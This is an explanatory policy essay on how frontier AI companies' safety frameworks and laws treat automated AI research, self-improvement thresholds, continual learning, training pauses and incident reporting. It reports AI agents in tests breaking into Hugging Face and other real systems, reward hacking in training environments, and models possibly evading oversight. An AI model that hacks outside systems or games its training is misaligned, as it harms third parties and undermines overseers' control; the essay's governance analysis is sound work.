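Doubling the pace of AI progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but stay well short of OpenAI's. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training computation and efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. Under OpenAI's Critical threshold, a step between model generations that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four, and doubling the pace would only cut it to ten.

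METR's November estimate of roughly a doubling almost exactly matches Anthropic's threshold. But if the normal yearly gain is 9 times, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to yearly gains of about 17 to 729 times. Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress, so people who accept the same figures could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

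In July, Anthropic clarified that it does not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down by as much. This fits the company's aim of detecting runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could take over a large part of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace stayed steady and people still did some of the work. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

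Google's acceleration threshold can't give much warning, because a model crosses it only once its use has already sped up AI progress. It also uses the word "substantially" without giving a number.

In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder and more subjective to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its earlier research threshold. The models had reached the top scores on most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. In August, Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence, according to a news report carried by Webull.

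OpenAI had outside organisations test GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity abilities, but not its capacity for self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company has a large commercial interest in the answer.

Vague thresholds are a problem even after a clear failure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in another model, Astra.

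### Do the frameworks cover internal research?

All three frameworks cover some internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards while it develops a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it. In practice, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and only a restricted group had access at first.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and Anthropic promises to apply this rule to any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model must be covered, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This is the most direct commitment on long research runs in the three frameworks, but it does not by itself require Anthropic to stop a run.

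Google requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release. For models that reach the automated-research thresholds, it also requires safeguards before "high-risk internal deployment", but explicitly not before further development. An agent that spends weeks improving the next model could count as either, so whether it needs safeguards first depends on how Google classifies the work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, approves of many of the changes but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

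### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

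The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents in their tests hacked real systems, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

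Each side has a reasonable argument. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has clearly affected the real world, but its developer meant to run the test in isolation. If the exemption applies even to these incidents, a company could run automated research on an unreleased model for a year before the Act covered any of it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks in its *Preparedness Framework*.

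California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a state law that covers developers' internal use of their own models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law doesn't limit how long a run may last or how much an agent may do without review.

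The federal government relies on a "voluntary framework" from a June 2026 executive order, which gives it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The government has more power than "voluntary" suggests, since the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Access shortly before release also comes too late to influence research that a model has already spent months doing.

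### When the model keeps changing

A rule that applies at release assumes the released model is the one people will use. As Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, continual learning would undermine this assumption. An audit before sale would miss any dangerous abilities a model picked up later, for example in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory.

Computing thresholds have a similar problem. The EU applies extra duties to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶, including later training by the developer. A model that started at 8 × 10²⁵ and used another 10²³ operations a day would cross California's threshold after 200 days, perhaps without any single update looking important. An agent that improves by rewriting its notes and tools would add nothing to the count, because its weights never change.

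Responsibility is also harder to assign when a model keeps learning. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but had little chance of noticing it, while the developer, which has the expertise to detect such problems, no longer controls the model. Rules that regulate the developer's general conduct rather than each model would also miss changes that users make later.

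Under its framework, Google checks for major changes in ability when it finishes a round of further training, but a system that learns continuously never finishes one. Anthropic reports every three to six months, which suits such a system better, though a lot can still change between reports. If the length of task that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, it will grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

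Regulators could require continuous monitoring of each copy of a system, or limit how models may learn. Wilf-Townsend warns that such monitoring could invade users' privacy, and that it may be hard to block harmful learning while allowing useful learning. Privacy is less of an obstacle to monitoring research inside a company, because the company already owns the logs. Regulators could also require new safety tests on fixed dates and whenever an agent's memory or weights have changed by a set amount.

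### What the summer pauses did

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what a pause can do. On 20 July, the company shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

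On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security environments because of its possible cyber abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that this increase offset about 85% of the decline.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. For every 100 GPUs in that work, Astra-class models lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so the total fell by about two.

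The July shutdown changed the environment that training runs shared, and the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. The August restriction, by contrast, applied to one class of model, so researchers could move to another.

A limit on a single model can still be worthwhile. OpenAI's restriction kept a model with dangerous cyber abilities in more secure environments, as the company intended. But such a limit does little to slow research as a whole, because researchers can use the freed GPUs to test ideas on other models and apply the best ones to the restricted model later. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this shift happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company that didn't could continue the same work under another model's name.

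The figures cover one week and one kind of training, and they don't show what the other models were doing. Some of the extra work may have been safety research. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments was used to test security and safety improvements, so the new restriction may also have displaced some of that testing.

To slow automated research, a rule would have to limit total computing power or cover every model above some level of ability. A limit on total computing power would also slow safety research unless regulators exempted it. OpenAI set a possible precedent for this by moving its safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. If a rule applied to only one company, a rival could rent the computing power that company stopped using, much as OpenAI's other models used the computing power that Astra lost.

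Anthropic has used pauses mainly to catch up on reviews. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than it could review them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and allowed them back only after they were repaired. The freeze did not prevent later faults. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings, and in the summer Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several more weeks.

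These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A company that bears this cost alone will be at a disadvantage.

### Should companies have to report automated research?

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. The shift in how it used its GPUs shows why this would be useful, because no outsider could have seen it. Someone who knew only about the restrictions on Astra might have concluded that OpenAI's research had slowed.

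A reporting law would need fixed definitions, or companies could choose the measures that suited them. OpenAI acknowledges that the easiest things to count, such as how much code its researchers produce, are hard to interpret. A more useful report would include total computing power for research, the share of it that agents use without human review, how often people have to intervene, and serious incidents. OpenAI already publishes some of these figures, so reporting them should cost the largest companies little. Anthropic wants rules that spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

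A stronger objection is that detailed reports could show competitors which methods work and help attackers find weak points. But companies can show a regulator or reviewer more than they publish. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see nearly the whole risk report, have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. It requires such a review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request one. A law could require such reviews for every large developer, without waiting for the company to decide that it has crossed its own threshold.

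Incidents need a closer look than a regular report can give. METR wants independent researchers to lead or check investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would interview staff and, in the most thorough investigations, remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This test would help show whether a planned fix addresses the cause, but it requires retraining models, which takes time and computing power. Companies also guard their training data closely.

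Anthropic plans to have METR review incidents at Anthropic, so outside investigation is possible without a law. But a company that invites investigators can choose which questions they investigate, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and a company that expects to look bad can refuse an investigation. Companies that investigate honestly may also attract more criticism than those that stay quiet, a disadvantage that a legal duty to investigate would remove.

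### Could an international agreement help?

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

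Internal research most lacks disclosure and independent checks, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But principles alone would not specify when a company should stop a run, and each country would still have to decide whether to enforce them. Inspectors would also need to track computing power across a whole company. Inspectors who checked only the most advanced model would have missed most of what happened at OpenAI in August.

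Competition is the main reason to want an agreement, but it also makes one difficult to reach. Anthropic will not commit to its strictest recommendations on its own, because it believes that if careful companies paused, the least careful would determine how fast the field moves. Google expects its recommended security levels to do little good unless the whole field adopts them. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each position is understandable, but together they let every company justify weaker rules by pointing to the others.

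Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model past its automated-research threshold and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. It has also promised to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't. It admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition applies. Mandatory reports could supply that information, so an agreement that required them might lead Anthropic to slow down under its own policy, even if the agreement had no power to halt research. That policy is voluntary, though, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.
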